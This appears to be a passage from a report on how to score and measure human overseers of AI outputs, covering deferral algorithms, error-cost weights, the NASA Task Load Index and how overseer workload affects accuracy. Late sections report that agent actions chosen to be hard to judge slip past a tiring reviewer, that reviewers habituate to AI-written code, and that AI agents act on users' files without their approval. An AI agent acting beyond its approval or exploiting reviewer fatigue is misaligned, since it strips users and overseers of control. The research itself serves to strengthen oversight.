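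Researchers have studied this mainly in "learning to defer", a branch of machine learning in which a system learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person. Early methods, from 2018 onwards, counted all errors equally and set no limit on how many cases a person could receive. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a system meant to fix both problems. The system estimates how likely the AI and each available analyst are to be right about each case, giving more weight to the more serious type of error. It then assigns a whole batch of cases at once, within each analyst's limit.

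The test used applications for bank accounts and nine simulated fraud analysts. Errors cost 8.4% less on average, and the system beat the main rival method in five of six scenarios. But the results depended on the cost ratio. In one set of scenarios, the rival method clearly beat random assignment at the standard ratio, but did no better than random when the cost of wrongly rejecting a customer was cut to a fifth.

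*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed limit with a queue. Each case sent for review adds to the wait for later ones, so the cost of escalating rises with the backlog. In one version of the model, the cost of clearing a queue of *n* cases is proportional to *n*(*n* + 1), so the tenth case adds ten times as much waiting time as the first. The best policy is to escalate a case if its expected error cost exceeds the review fee plus the cost of the extra congestion. A doubtful case may therefore be worth reviewing when the queue is short but not when it is long.

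In tests on medical exam questions, taking the queue into account made a large difference when reviewers fell behind, but none when they could clear each case before the next arrived. In the model, reviewers are always right, so it probably overstates the value of a review.

A fixed *b* can't reflect such changes. An organisation could raise it when the queue is long, but only if overseers can see the queue before they decide. Otherwise Chloe would lose points for congestion she didn't know about.

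Saketos and colleagues also point out that escalation provides evidence about the AI's accuracy, a benefit the score leaves out. Their system gets no feedback on the answers it accepts, so the algorithm escalates more while it has little evidence. In live oversight, a review that confirms the AI's output counts as needless in the score, but it still gives the organisation some evidence of how reliable the AI is.

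### Where the weights come from

Weights are easiest to defend when they are based on monetary costs. A firm that checks invoices knows what its reviewers earn and can work out what past mistakes cost it. The method works less well when the person harmed is outside the firm, because a wrongly refused loan may cost the lender little and the applicant a great deal.

Harm estimates count consequences directly. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* simulates a breast-screening service that lets an AI rule out low-risk mammograms without a radiologist. With a cautious cut-off, the service would have 41,127 fewer mammograms to read and would miss between 0 and 49 cancers, depending on the assumptions. With a less cautious one, it would have 85,220 fewer to read and would miss between 121 and 223 cancers. By moving from the first cut-off to the second,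 the service would miss about one more cancer for every 250 to 400 readings saved. Somebody still has to decide whether that trade is acceptable, and the study deliberately recommends no cut-off.

One way to set the weights is to ask people. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, asked 75 patients and 50 healthcare professionals to choose between two versions of a CT scan for bowel cancer. The enhanced version found one more cancer per 5,000 people screened but caused more false alarms, each leading to an unnecessary colonoscopy. The researchers raised the number of false alarms until participants switched to the standard scan. The median patient accepted 4,250 false alarms to find one more cancer, and the median professional accepted 1,250. To find one more polyp, a growth that can turn into cancer,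 they accepted 22 and six.

Weights can also come from an existing policy. In England and Wales, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) generally recommends an urgent cancer referral when a patient's symptoms carry at least a 3% risk of cancer. *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?* (Nicholson, Funston and colleagues, 2025) explains that in 2015 NICE lowered the threshold from 5%, relying on clinicians' consensus about how to balance earlier diagnosis against unnecessary anxiety and an overburdened health service. Of 100 patients right at the 3% threshold, three have cancer and 97 don't, so the policy accepts about 32 false alarms per cancer.

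| Source | False alarms accepted per extra cancer found |
|---|---|
| NICE threshold before 2015 (5%) | 19 |
| NICE threshold since 2015 (3%) | 32 |
| Professionals in the study by Boone and colleagues | 1,250 |
| Patients in the same study | 4,250 |

These figures concern different tests, and a colonoscopy is not the same burden as a referral, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. Patients were thinking about their own health and didn't have to staff the clinics, while NICE had to consider both patients' health and staffing. An overseer who took the patients' figure literally would flag any output with more than about a one-in-4,000 chance of hiding a cancer, which in practice means nearly all outputs.

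A small change in policy can require much more capacity. According to *Incidence of ‘Low-Risk but Not No-Risk’ Features of Cancer*, lowering the NICE threshold to 2% would make 8% more patients eligible for urgent referral across 11 types of cancer, but lowering it to 1% would make 136% more eligible. Nicholson and colleagues argue for a lower threshold on pathways where the next step is a cheap and harmless test, and a higher one where it is an endoscopy. They would choose each threshold by cost-effectiveness analysis.

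They also warn against confusing the average risk above a cut-off with the risk at the cut-off. Women whose CA125 blood test is at or above the usual cut-off have a 9% risk of ovarian cancer on average, but a woman exactly at the cut-off has a risk of only 1%. The same mistake is easy to make with Chloe's escalations. Sixteen of the 60, or 27%, were wrong outputs, which is above a 20% threshold. But that average could include 30 cases with a 50% chance of error and 30 with almost none, and escalating the second group would waste the reviewer's time.

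Policies on error rates also imply weights. The fraud dataset that Alves and colleagues used came with the target of catching as much fraud as possible while wrongly rejecting no more than 5% of legitimate customers. They calculated that this target meant treating a missed fraud as about 18 times as bad as a wrongful rejection. Doing the same calculation for an existing rule is an easy way to start, because managers who have never thought about weights can usually say whether a ratio like 18 sounds too high.

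### Harms that people refuse to price

Some people refuse to trade missed cancers against false alarms. In the CT study, 30 of the 122 participants included in the analysis preferred the test that found more cancers however many false alarms it caused. *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, found that participants similarly preferred extra anxiety for many women to a missed cancer for one.

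Economists usually reply that refusing to set a weight only hides the one already in use. A hospital that lets overseers accept some outputs without a second review has accepted some risk of a missed bleed, and anyone can calculate the weight it gives a miss from its escalation rule. Taken literally, an infinite weight would require the hospital to escalate every case and then have a third person check the senior reviewer. In the CT study, about a third of the participants who initially refused to make a trade-off changed their minds after the researchers explained the potential harms of false alarms.

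This reply shows that trade-offs are unavoidable, but not that every harm should be added into one total. The value that past practice implies for a harm may just reflect a tight budget. Even a sensible average can be wrong for the person affected. Flores, Schiff and colleagues note that patients may agree about the value of survival but disagree about how bad a treatment's side effects are. Discrimination is even harder to include in a total, because fast service for most applicants doesn't compensate those who are treated unfairly.

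For such harms, a minimum standard of the kind described earlier is better than a weight. Setting it still requires judging how much risk to tolerate. The standard can't be zero misses, because the only sure way to meet that would be to never accept an AI decision.

### Fixing the weights before seeing the results

Anyone who has seen the table of results can put Ben or Chloe first by picking a suitable value of *a*, and can find a respectable argument for it. An organisation should therefore settle the weights before it scores anyone:

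1. Write down the cost of a review, a miss and a false override, with the source of each figure and the people who agreed to it.
2. Work out the escalation threshold that the weights imply, and ask experienced staff whether they would want a colleague to follow it. If they wouldn't, change the weights now.
3. Choose a lowest and highest plausible value for each weight.
4. Tell overseers the threshold before the scoring period starts.
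5. Report the scores across the whole range, and state the values at which the ranking changes.

The range should be wide enough to cover real disagreement but leave out values that nobody would defend. Flores, Schiff and colleagues show why with four models that predict breast cancer risk. Doctors disagree about how high the risk should be before they offer the preventive drug tamoxifen, and common thresholds fall between 1.66% and 3%. One model was the worst of the four when averaged over every possible threshold but the best within the range doctors use. Small changes to the ends of that range didn't alter the result.

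Suppose the organisation had agreed beforehand on a single weight for all misclassifications, with *a* between 2 and 10 and *b* between 0.25 and 1. Ben and Chloe would then tie at a value of *a* between 2.9 and 5.3, depending on *b*. Ben would rank first if errors had a lower weight than that, Chloe would rank first if they had a higher one, and Ana would never rank first. If the agreed range for *a* had been 6 to 10, Chloe would have ranked first throughout.

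The tie point is uncertain because it depends on a few errors. If Ben had caught one more wrong output, the tie point at *b* = 0.5 would have moved from 3.7 to 4.1. When the agreed weights fall that close to a tie, the organisation should report the two overseers as level.

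## Measuring workload with the NASA Task Load Index

The scores so far don't measure how hard people work to achieve them. The usual tool for this is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. Hart and Staveland introduced it in 1988 in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, drawing on 16 experiments that ranged from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulation.

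In the NASA Task Load Index, workload is the burden on a person of reaching a particular level of performance, so it depends on the person as well as the task. The same 200 scans may be light work for an experienced radiologist and exhausting for a trainee.

### The six scales

| Scale | What it asks | Ends of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task took | Low to high |
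| Physical demand | How much physical activity it took | Low to high |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure the person felt | Low to high |
| Performance | How successful the person thinks they were, and how satisfied they are with that | Good to poor |
| Effort | How hard the person had to work to perform at that level | Low to high |
| Frustration | How insecure, irritated and stressed the person felt, as opposed to content and relaxed | Low to high |

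People mark a point on each of the six scales, and each mark converts to a number from 0 to 100. A higher number means a heavier load on every scale, including performance, where 0 is good and 100 is poor.

None of the scales covers fatigue. Hart and Staveland tested a fatigue scale but dropped it because it was largely unrelated to people's ratings of overall workload. An organisation concerned about fatigue among overseers should therefore ask about it separately.

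### Weighted and raw scores

In the original procedure, people also judge how much each scale matters:

1. They see all 15 possible pairs of scales and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload.
2. The number of times they pick a scale, from 0 to 5, becomes its weight. The six weights add up to 15.
3. The scorer multiplies each rating by its weight, adds up the results and divides by 15.

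Raw TLX skips the comparisons and takes the plain average of the six ratings. Suppose Ben fills in the questionnaire after his 200 cases:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 65 | 3 | 195 |
| Performance | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| Effort | 75 | 4 | 300 |
| Frustration | 45 | 2 | 90 |
| **Total** | **300** | **15** | **1,010** |

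His weighted score is 1,010/15, or about 67, and his Raw TLX is 300/6 = 50. The weighted score is higher because the scales he rated highest also have the largest weights, while physical demand lowers only the raw average. A team that uses weights can't compare its scores with another team's Raw TLX scores.

Hart and Staveland introduced the weights because people mean different things by "workload" and because different tasks are demanding in different ways. But the paired comparisons are a crude measure of what matters to someone. Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues (2021), in *Weight watchers*, point out that nobody can rate two scales as equally important, because they have to choose one from every pair. Anyone who chooses consistently ends up with the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, as Ben did. The top scale then gets a third of the total weight, even if Ben thinks it accounts for most of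 his workload, and the bottom scale gets none.

Virtanen and colleagues still consider Raw TLX justified only when the six scales matter about equally. They would rather ask people directly how important each scale is, for instance by having them give the most important scale 100 points and each of the others up to 100. The evidence that weighting helps is mixed. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) reviewed 550 studies, 29 of which compared Raw TLX with the weighted version. Raw TLX was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, and Hart concluded that users could choose either.

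Raw TLX is the better choice for overseers who will answer many times because it is quicker and easier to explain. As with a composite score, it is best to publish the separate ratings too.

### What validation studies found

Hart and Staveland first checked the finished index with six men who performed 13 kinds of task. Together, the six ratings accounted for 86% of the variation in the men's ratings of their overall workload. In a separate study, people rated the same tasks again four weeks later, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.83. These results show that the index is fairly stable and matches people's general impression of their workload, but not that the impression is right.

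A larger study tested Raw TLX on work that resembles oversight. *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index* (Said, Gozdzik and colleagues, 2020) pooled 1,160 questionnaires from about 130 anaesthesia and intensive-care staff at three hospitals in Switzerland and Germany. In most tasks, participants looked briefly at a patient's vital signs on a screen and then recalled the patient's condition. In others, they interpreted blood-clotting results. The researchers left out physical demand and averaged the other five scales.

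With no agreed measure of workload to compare against, they checked whether the scores moved as expected:

- Scores rose when participants had to do simple sums at the same time.
- Scores were lower when participants got the task right or felt confident.
- Staff physicians scored about eight points lower than residents, who were still in training.
- Scores were about six points lower in the second half of the session than in the first.
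- Men and women didn't differ significantly, and the researchers had no reason to think they would.

Scores were also about 14 points lower with two new displays that turn readings into pictures, such as an animated patient. This evidence is weaker because participants could see which display they were using and the research group had invented and patented both. The result for distraction is more convincing because everyone would expect a second task to add to the load. But all the tests took place away from real patients, and the study didn't compare the ratings with physical signs of stress.

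In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion about using the index in human-computer interaction (HCI). In their experiment, 98 people typed with a single key, pressing it when the right group of letters lit up. Each group stayed lit for a second in the easy version and half a second in the hard one. The hard version took about twice as many steps per character, yet its average Raw TLX score was 48, compared with 52 for the easy version, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

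This result may reflect the experiment more than the index. The hard version took twice as many steps, but each step was half as long, so both groups typed about two words a minute by the researchers' formula. The two versions may have felt similarly demanding. Each person also tried only one version, so differences in how people use the scales could have hidden a small effect.

Ratings can detect changes in a computer task when the same people try each version. In *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026), 54 people bought items on three versions of a mock shopping website. Their average Raw TLX was about 20 on the ordinary site, 26 on one with extra constraints and 33 on one that hid item names until the cursor passed over them. An organisation comparing two review screens should have each overseer use both, in varying order.

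### Giving the questionnaire to overseers

The first decision is when to ask for ratings. Hart and Staveland note that people have direct access only to their most recent experience. If Ben rates a whole day at five o'clock, a frantic last half-hour may count for more than a quiet morning. It is also unclear whether his rating reflects the day's average load, its peak or its total. Asking after each block of cases reduces both problems, and the six ratings take less than a minute. Everyone should answer at the same points, before learning how many cases they got right.

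The performance scale needs particular care because low scores mean good performance. Taylor (2026), in *Tipping the Scales*, found that this reversal confuses people and leads to wrong responses. Suppose Ben thinks he did well and marks 75 instead of 25 because he assumes that a high number means success. His Raw TLX rises from 50 to 58, a change about as large as the difference between residents and staff physicians in the hospital study. Clear labels help, such as those in *Just Like This* (2026), a study of computer graphics tools, where the performance slider runs from "perfect" at 0 to "failed" at 100. Hart and Staveland advise against collecting ratings aloud, partly because of this confusion.

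Physical demand hardly matters when people review cases at a desk. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) reports ratings from 18 people who designed criteria for judging whether an AI system is fair. On a scale from 0 to 21, they rated mental demand at 11.9 on average and physical demand at 2.7. Leaving out physical demand would have raised their average workload from 7.0 to 7.9. Including a rating that stays near zero also makes the average less sensitive to changes in the others. If a better screen lowered each of Ben's other five ratings by 12 points, his Raw TLX would fall by only 10 points.

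Dropping the scale is reasonable, but it creates a different instrument. Hart says that people who modify the index should check that the new version works, and warns that calling it "NASA-TLX" makes results hard to compare. The safest course is to collect all six ratings, report the ordinary Raw TLX, and give any shorter average a different name.

People also use the scales differently. Some avoid the ends, and others adjust their answers to the range of tasks they have just done. A Raw TLX of 50 from Ben and 40 from Chloe therefore doesn't establish that Ben's work was harder. Hart and Staveland suggest giving people examples of light and heavy tasks first, to give them common reference points. For overseers, the examples could be a short batch of obvious cases and a short batch of difficult ones. Comparing Ben's ratings with his own earlier ones is still better than comparing them with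 Chloe's.

In one of Hart and Staveland's studies, workload ratings given on a computer averaged seven points higher than those given on paper, although the tasks ranked in much the same order. An organisation that switches from paper forms to an app could easily mistake this difference for a rise in workload.

There is no agreed level at which workload becomes too high, and Hart doubts that a single limit could work for all tasks. Babaei and colleagues cite a review of 556 papers in which the average score was 42. They also cite two groups who had nothing to do but wait and still averaged 12 and 15. These figures give a rough sense of the scale, but they aren't enough to tell whether Ben's 50 is safe.

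Quiet work doesn't always score low. Hart points out that watching for rare problems can create a very high workload because it is boring. Overseeing an AI tool that seldom makes mistakes may therefore be tedious and still tiring.

### Self-rated performance and measured accuracy

The performance scale causes a bigger problem when workload is used alongside accuracy, as in formulas that combine the two. People use this scale to rate how well they *think* they did. Ana, who accepted all 200 outputs, might rate her performance as excellent because nobody has told her about the 20 errors she missed, and that rating would lower her workload score.

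Accurate self-ratings would also be a problem, because an overseer who did well and knew it would get credit twice, once for accuracy and again for a lower workload. Some of the correlation between workload and accuracy would then exist only because both scores include success. If Ben learned about his 18 misclassifications and changed his performance rating from 25 to 55, his Raw TLX would rise from 50 to 55, even though the work he did hadn't changed.

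Hart and Staveland's own data also support treating this scale separately. Its correlation with overall workload was 0.46, compared with 0.67 to 0.84 for the other five. In the hospital study, self-rated performance changed most with the new displays, by 18 points. The other four scales fell by 11 to 17 points, so the improvement didn't depend on self-rated performance alone.

The simplest remedy is to leave the performance scale out of any workload score reported alongside accuracy. This removes the most direct overlap between the two measures, but some remains because people who think they did badly also tend to feel frustrated. Hart and Staveland found a correlation of 0.57 between the performance and frustration scales.

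The performance rating is still worth reporting separately. Comparing it with measured accuracy shows whether overseers know how well they are doing, which matters because people who misjudge their own ability also delegate the wrong cases.

The choice of scales can change the figure as much as a real change in the work would:

| Version of the index | Ben's score |
|---|---|
| Weighted | 67 |
| Raw TLX | 50 |
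| Raw average without physical demand | 58 |
| Raw average without performance | 55 |
| Raw average without either | 66 |

### Criticisms and replies

In *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023) reject combining the ratings into a total. Their objection is based on the level of measurement, which determines what arithmetic the numbers can support. If the ratings only rank experiences, 80 is more than 70, but the difference between them may not equal the difference between 45 and 55. Suppose a new screen lowers Ben's mental demand from 80 to 70 and raises his frustration from 45 to 55. His Raw TLX stays at 50, but unless the two changes are equal in size, this doesn't show that his workload is unchanged.

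There is some evidence that equal differences in NASA Task Load Index scores don't represent equal differences in workload. Babaei and colleagues describe research in which ratings followed an S-shaped curve as workload increased. A score of 80 therefore doesn't mean a third more workload than a score of 60.

Hart and Staveland accepted from the start that the steps on their rating scales might not be equal. They defended the ratings on practical grounds, saying that they varied by an acceptable amount and changed reliably when the researchers changed the task. That is a good reason to trust a large drop on most of the scales, which no reasonable choice of steps would reverse, but not a three-point difference or one that depends on a gain on one scale offsetting a loss on another.

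Others accept a combined score but worry that it may obscure what is causing the workload, an argument that *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) attributes to Kosch and colleagues. Time pressure and a confusing screen could produce the same score, though the first calls for more staff and the second for a redesign. Hart recommends looking at the separate ratings, which she considers one of the index's main strengths. Babaei and colleagues object to relying on these ratings alone, because the six scales were included as correlates of workload and nobody has shown that they are its components. Hart's argument is stronger for an employer deciding what to fix, because a high rating for time pressure is useful whether or not time pressure is strictly part of workload.

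The six scales also correlate with one another. Hart replies that this is expected if they all measure aspects of the same thing. But the correlation weakens the case for asking six questions, since fewer might be enough.

It is less clear what the index measures. In a sample of 75 papers from CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, Babaei and colleagues found 22 different terms for what it measures, including "difficulty" and "cognitive load". In their typing experiment, the index's correlation with another workload questionnaire was only 0.23. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019), in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, treat such disagreement between measures as a general problem in the field. The *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) page of the HRI Scale Database, a collection of questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction, rates the index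 at just 38% on a checklist of good practice in developing scales.

One reply is that concepts such as workload exist to make predictions, a view that *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* describes, so a workload score doesn't have to match anything inside a person's head. The index would still have to predict something useful, and in the typing experiment it predicted speed only weakly. People who reported less workload typed faster, but the correlation was only −0.23. An organisation could run its own test by checking whether overseers with unusually high workload ratings in one block of cases miss more errors in the next.

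### Other ways to measure workload

| Method | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Single rating during the work | The overseer gives one workload rating every few minutes | It interrupts the work and doesn't show the cause |
| Response time | The software records how long each case takes | A fast decision may mean an easy case or no checking |
| Secondary task | The overseer also responds to an occasional sound, and slow responses suggest little spare capacity | The extra task adds to the workload |
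| Physiological measures | Sensors record signals such as heart activity, pupil size or brain activity | Experts disagree on which signals are reliable, and many need special equipment |

Single-rating scales are the best of these for showing *when* the load peaks. The Instantaneous Self-Assessment, for example, asks people for repeated ratings during a task, so an employer could see whether the load rises in the third hour or whenever the queue grows.

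Response times are the easiest measure to collect because most review software already records them, but they are easy to misread. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, 193 people accepted or rejected a program's recommendations. Those with a more reliable program decided faster, but they were also more likely to accept its advice when it was wrong. A more transparent display lowered workload and sped up decisions without fixing this problem. Faster decisions and lower workload therefore don't show that someone is still checking the advice.

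Secondary tasks and sensors suit a laboratory better than an office. Few hospitals would want to distract a radiologist with sounds to measure spare capacity. For routine use, a sensible combination is Raw TLX after each block and response times from the software. Employers can add single ratings when they need to find out when workload peaks.

### Forecasting workload with AI

All these methods need a person to do the work first. Kuo and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could forecast the ratings instead. They had 162 people draft emails, shop on a website or question a chatbot to solve a mystery. Each person did an ordinary version and two harder ones. An agent running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then predicted their ratings. It did best when it attempted the task itself while playing the part of a human, and its forecasts then had a correlation of up to 0.83 with the average human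 ratings.

That figure is less impressive than it looks because the researchers calculated it across all six scales at once, so an agent could do fairly well just by knowing that computer work is more mentally than physically demanding. The forecasts were also far too low for some tasks. People gave the ordinary email task an average Raw TLX of 48, while the best method predicted about 10. Adjusting the forecasts to match human ratings reduced such errors, but this requires collecting those ratings first.

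The agent correctly predicted that both harder versions of each task would have a higher workload than the ordinary one, but it was less reliable at comparing the harder versions with each other. On the shopping website, people found the hidden item names more demanding than the extra constraints (33 against 26), but the agent predicted the opposite (25 against 31). It also reversed the order on the email task, as did Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 when the researchers repeated that test.

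A designer could use such forecasts to catch a review screen that adds needless work before asking any overseers to try it. The designer would still need ratings from people to choose between two new screens, and Kuo and colleagues don't propose replacing user studies. A forecast based only on the task also can't account for Ben sleeping badly or his queue doubling after lunch.

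## Putting workload and accuracy together

An employer might care about workload because overloaded people make more errors, or because exhausting work is bad for people even when they make no errors. The score already deducts points for errors, including those caused by overload, so it doesn't need another term for them, but it may need one for exhaustion.

### Error rates at different loads

*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) measured how error rates change with the number of cases. Participants watched a simulated radar screen and classified each object as hostile or harmless, using a decision tree based on details such as speed and altitude. They had two minutes to classify 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects. If they ran out of time, software labelled the remaining objects more or less at random.

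Someone who followed the tree perfectly would flag 87% of hostile objects and 4.6% of harmless ones. The measured rates stayed within about ten percentage points of a simple model in which each object takes 12 seconds, so a person finishes ten per round and the rest get random labels. This table shows what the model implies:

| Objects in two minutes | Hostile objects flagged | Harmless objects flagged |
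|---|---|---|
| 6 or 9 | 87% | 5% |
| 12 | 81% | 12% |
| 15 | 75% | 20% |

Sensitivity (d′) falls from about 2.8 to 1.5, even though the model assumes that people judge each object they reach as accurately as before. A low d′ on a busy day may therefore mean that people didn't finish their work, in which case they need fewer cases rather than more training. These figures may understate the effect of heavy loads, because the researchers excluded ten of the 28 participants for completing less than 55% of the objects. Participants could also rest between rounds, so the experiment provides little evidence about fatigue.

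Kaza and colleagues then used the error rates to decide which objects software should refer to a person. For each object, the software calculates

*benefit of referring = expected cost if the software decides − expected cost if a person decides at that load*

In the experiment, the penalty was 12 points for missing a hostile object and 8 for a false alarm. If the software estimates a 40% chance that an object is hostile, its own decision would lose 4.8 points on average. By the rates in the table, a person with nine objects would lose 0.8 points and a person with 15 would lose 2.2, so referring the object is worthwhile at either load. If the chance is only 5%, the software would lose 0.6 points, compared with 0.4 for the person with nine objects and 1.7 for the person with 15, so an overloaded person should not get this object.

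The algorithm tries each possible load, picks the objects with the largest benefit at that load, and keeps whichever load gives the largest total benefit. In a second experiment, with usable data from 14 people, the algorithm led to significantly lower costs than referring seven of every 30 objects at random. Both methods used the load-dependent error rates, so the gain probably came mostly from choosing the right objects. In simulations, referring a fixed number of well-chosen objects did almost as well as varying the number from batch to batch. If that holds elsewhere, an employer can give overseers a steady caseload without losing much accuracy.

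### Hard decisions and wrong suggestions

Unlike the radar operators, who never saw the software's answer, most overseers see the AI's output and can simply accept it when they are short of time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in computational pathology in which time pressure raised an index of reliance on AI advice from 0.48 to 0.54. This small but significant increase doesn't by itself mean more errors, because some of the advice was right.

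Difficult cases may have a much larger effect. In *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance* (Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues, 2024), 34 people identified objects in noisy images. They answered alone, saw a suggestion from an AI that was right 80% of the time, then answered again. The researchers recorded brain activity during the first answer with an electroencephalography (EEG) cap and used the signals to classify each decision as low or high mental workload.

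Relative self-reliance, which is roughly how often people stick to a right answer when the AI is wrong, was far lower when workload was high. The odds ratio was 0.101, so the odds of resisting a wrong suggestion were about a tenth as high. If people resisted 90% of wrong suggestions at low workload, they would resist only about 48% at high workload. They did not make up for this by adopting right suggestions significantly more often. People and the AI together were more accurate than either alone on low-workload decisions, but less accurate than the AI alone on high-workload ones. Heat maps showing which parts of the image the AI had relied on made no significant difference.

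The drop in self-reliance may partly reflect how the researchers counted over-reliance. Each image had four possible answers, so a participant could start with one wrong answer and switch to a different wrong answer from the AI. The researchers counted these switches as over-reliance, although the participant had no right answer to give up. Participants give more wrong first answers on hard images, so there are more chances for these switches to happen.

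The workload in this experiment came from the difficulty of the images, not their number, so shorter shifts might do nothing to prevent this kind of over-reliance. Escalating the hard cases to a senior reviewer could help if that reviewer finds them easier.

### When the reviewer gets tired

Escalation also adds to the senior reviewer's load. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who tires. An AI agent proposes 125 actions on a computer, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. Software gives each action a risk score and escalates those above a threshold to the reviewer, who is perfectly reliable up to some number of reviews, the "capacity". After that,

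*reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity)*

down to a minimum of 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would catch every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, half of them by the 50th review and a fifth from the 65th.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the software escalates everything |
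|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the software escalates more than the safest share of actions, the extra ones are those it rates as less risky. Each one tires the reviewer a little more before the next dangerous action arrives, so escalating more actions can make the system less safe.

This result comes from a model, not a human study. As Turan points out, it follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire. It also depends on how soon they tire. A reviewer with a capacity of 125 would catch everything, so the safest policy would be to escalate every action. The formula doesn't include breaks for the reviewer to recover, and nobody has fitted it to real people.

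Under the model, Chloe's needless escalations can cause her senior reviewer to miss more wrong outputs, an effect her score leaves out. Suppose the reviewer has a capacity of 25 and the 16 wrong outputs are spread evenly among Chloe's 60 escalations. The reviewer would catch about 13 of them. If Chloe escalated only 40 cases, still including all 16 wrong outputs, the reviewer would catch about 15.

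### Why workload ratings and performance diverge

Even if heavy loads cause errors, overseers who report a high workload often do no worse than others. Yeh and Wickens (1984), in *Why Do Performance and Subjective Workload Measures Dissociate?*, offered one explanation based on three experiments. When a task leads people to invest more effort, their performance improves and their workload ratings rise. They also found that ratings depend more than performance does on how many tasks people are doing at once, and less on how much those tasks compete for the same mental resources.

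Matthews and colleagues list ten correlations between workload ratings and performance on demanding tasks. Only four showed the expected link between higher overall workload and worse performance. In three experiments on vigilance (watching for rare signals), people who reported more *effort* detected the signals better, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.32. Of the tasks in this research, vigilance tasks are the most like checking an AI that is usually right. A score that deducts points for effort could therefore penalise the overseers who catch the most errors.

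Workload ratings can also miss a load that shows up in other measurements. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, asked 20 computer science students to read code with and without an AI assistant. As a secondary task, the students pressed a button whenever a small motor buzzed on their arm or shoulder, every three to five seconds. With the assistant, their responses were 11.2% slower, a sign of less spare capacity, but their ratings on the NASA Task Load Index didn't change. They also showed no sign of understanding the code better with the assistant, though most scored near the maximum either way. The sample was small, and the students were novices.

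A low workload may also mean that someone has stopped checking. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for open-source projects. Reviewers approved 28% of submissions in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42% in the latest tenth. Over the same period, their comments on specific lines of code fell from an average of 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Reviewers whose approval rates rose the most also tended to cut their comments the most. In the same projects, approval rates for code written by people didn't rise.

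Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload is the most likely explanation, but they had no direct measure of code quality, and the agents received updates during the study. If the code got better, approving more of it with fewer comments would have been sensible. Waiting time is also a poor measure of effort. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which could look like more careful checking, but submissions may just have waited longer in the queue.

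People sometimes openly give up on checking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about AI agents that work with users' files. In 80 of them, a contributing factor was that the agent acted without the user's approval. Some users choose a setting that allows this because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests per session, but the setting also removes their oversight of those actions.

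### Reporting workload and accuracy side by side

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe check their 200 cases on a busy day, with the same results as before, and their Raw TLX scores are 20, 70 and 45. (Ben's score of 50 in the previous section came from a quieter day.) The table uses the additive scores that deduct five points for each misclassification and half a point for each needless escalation.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
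|---|---|---|---|
| Additive score | 0.40 | 0.46 | **0.55** |
| Raw TLX | 20 | 70 | 45 |
| Ratio: score ÷ (TLX/100) | **2.00** | 0.66 | 1.22 |
| Penalty: score − 0.2 × TLX/100 | 0.36 | 0.32 | **0.46** |
| Limit: score if TLX is at most 60 | 0.40 | Over the limit | **0.55** |

People use the rating scales differently, so these comparisons are more reliable if the same staff have tried all three ways of working shown in the columns.

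The simplest option is to report only the first two rows. Chloe's way of working has a higher score and a lower workload than Ben's, so it is better however much anyone cares about workload. This conclusion needs only the order of the ratings, so it holds even if equal steps on the scale are not equal amounts of workload. Ana and Chloe are harder to compare, because Chloe's score is 0.15 higher but her workload is 25 points higher too, and the numbers don't show whether the higher score is worth the extra workload.

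*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tests how bonuses affect people's use of AI advice. Like most experiments in this field, it separately measures the number of tasks completed, the accuracy of the human-AI team, reliance and cognitive load. Reporting workload and accuracy side by side suits research and the choice between two screens, where one may be better on both. It is less useful for ranking many options, most of which involve a trade-off.

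### Dividing accuracy by workload

A ratio shows how much accuracy an organisation gets per unit of workload. Some learning researchers use a similar ratio. For example, *Which Presentation Speed Is Better for Learning Basketball Tactical Actions* divides players' game performance by their mental effort to compare ways of teaching tactics.

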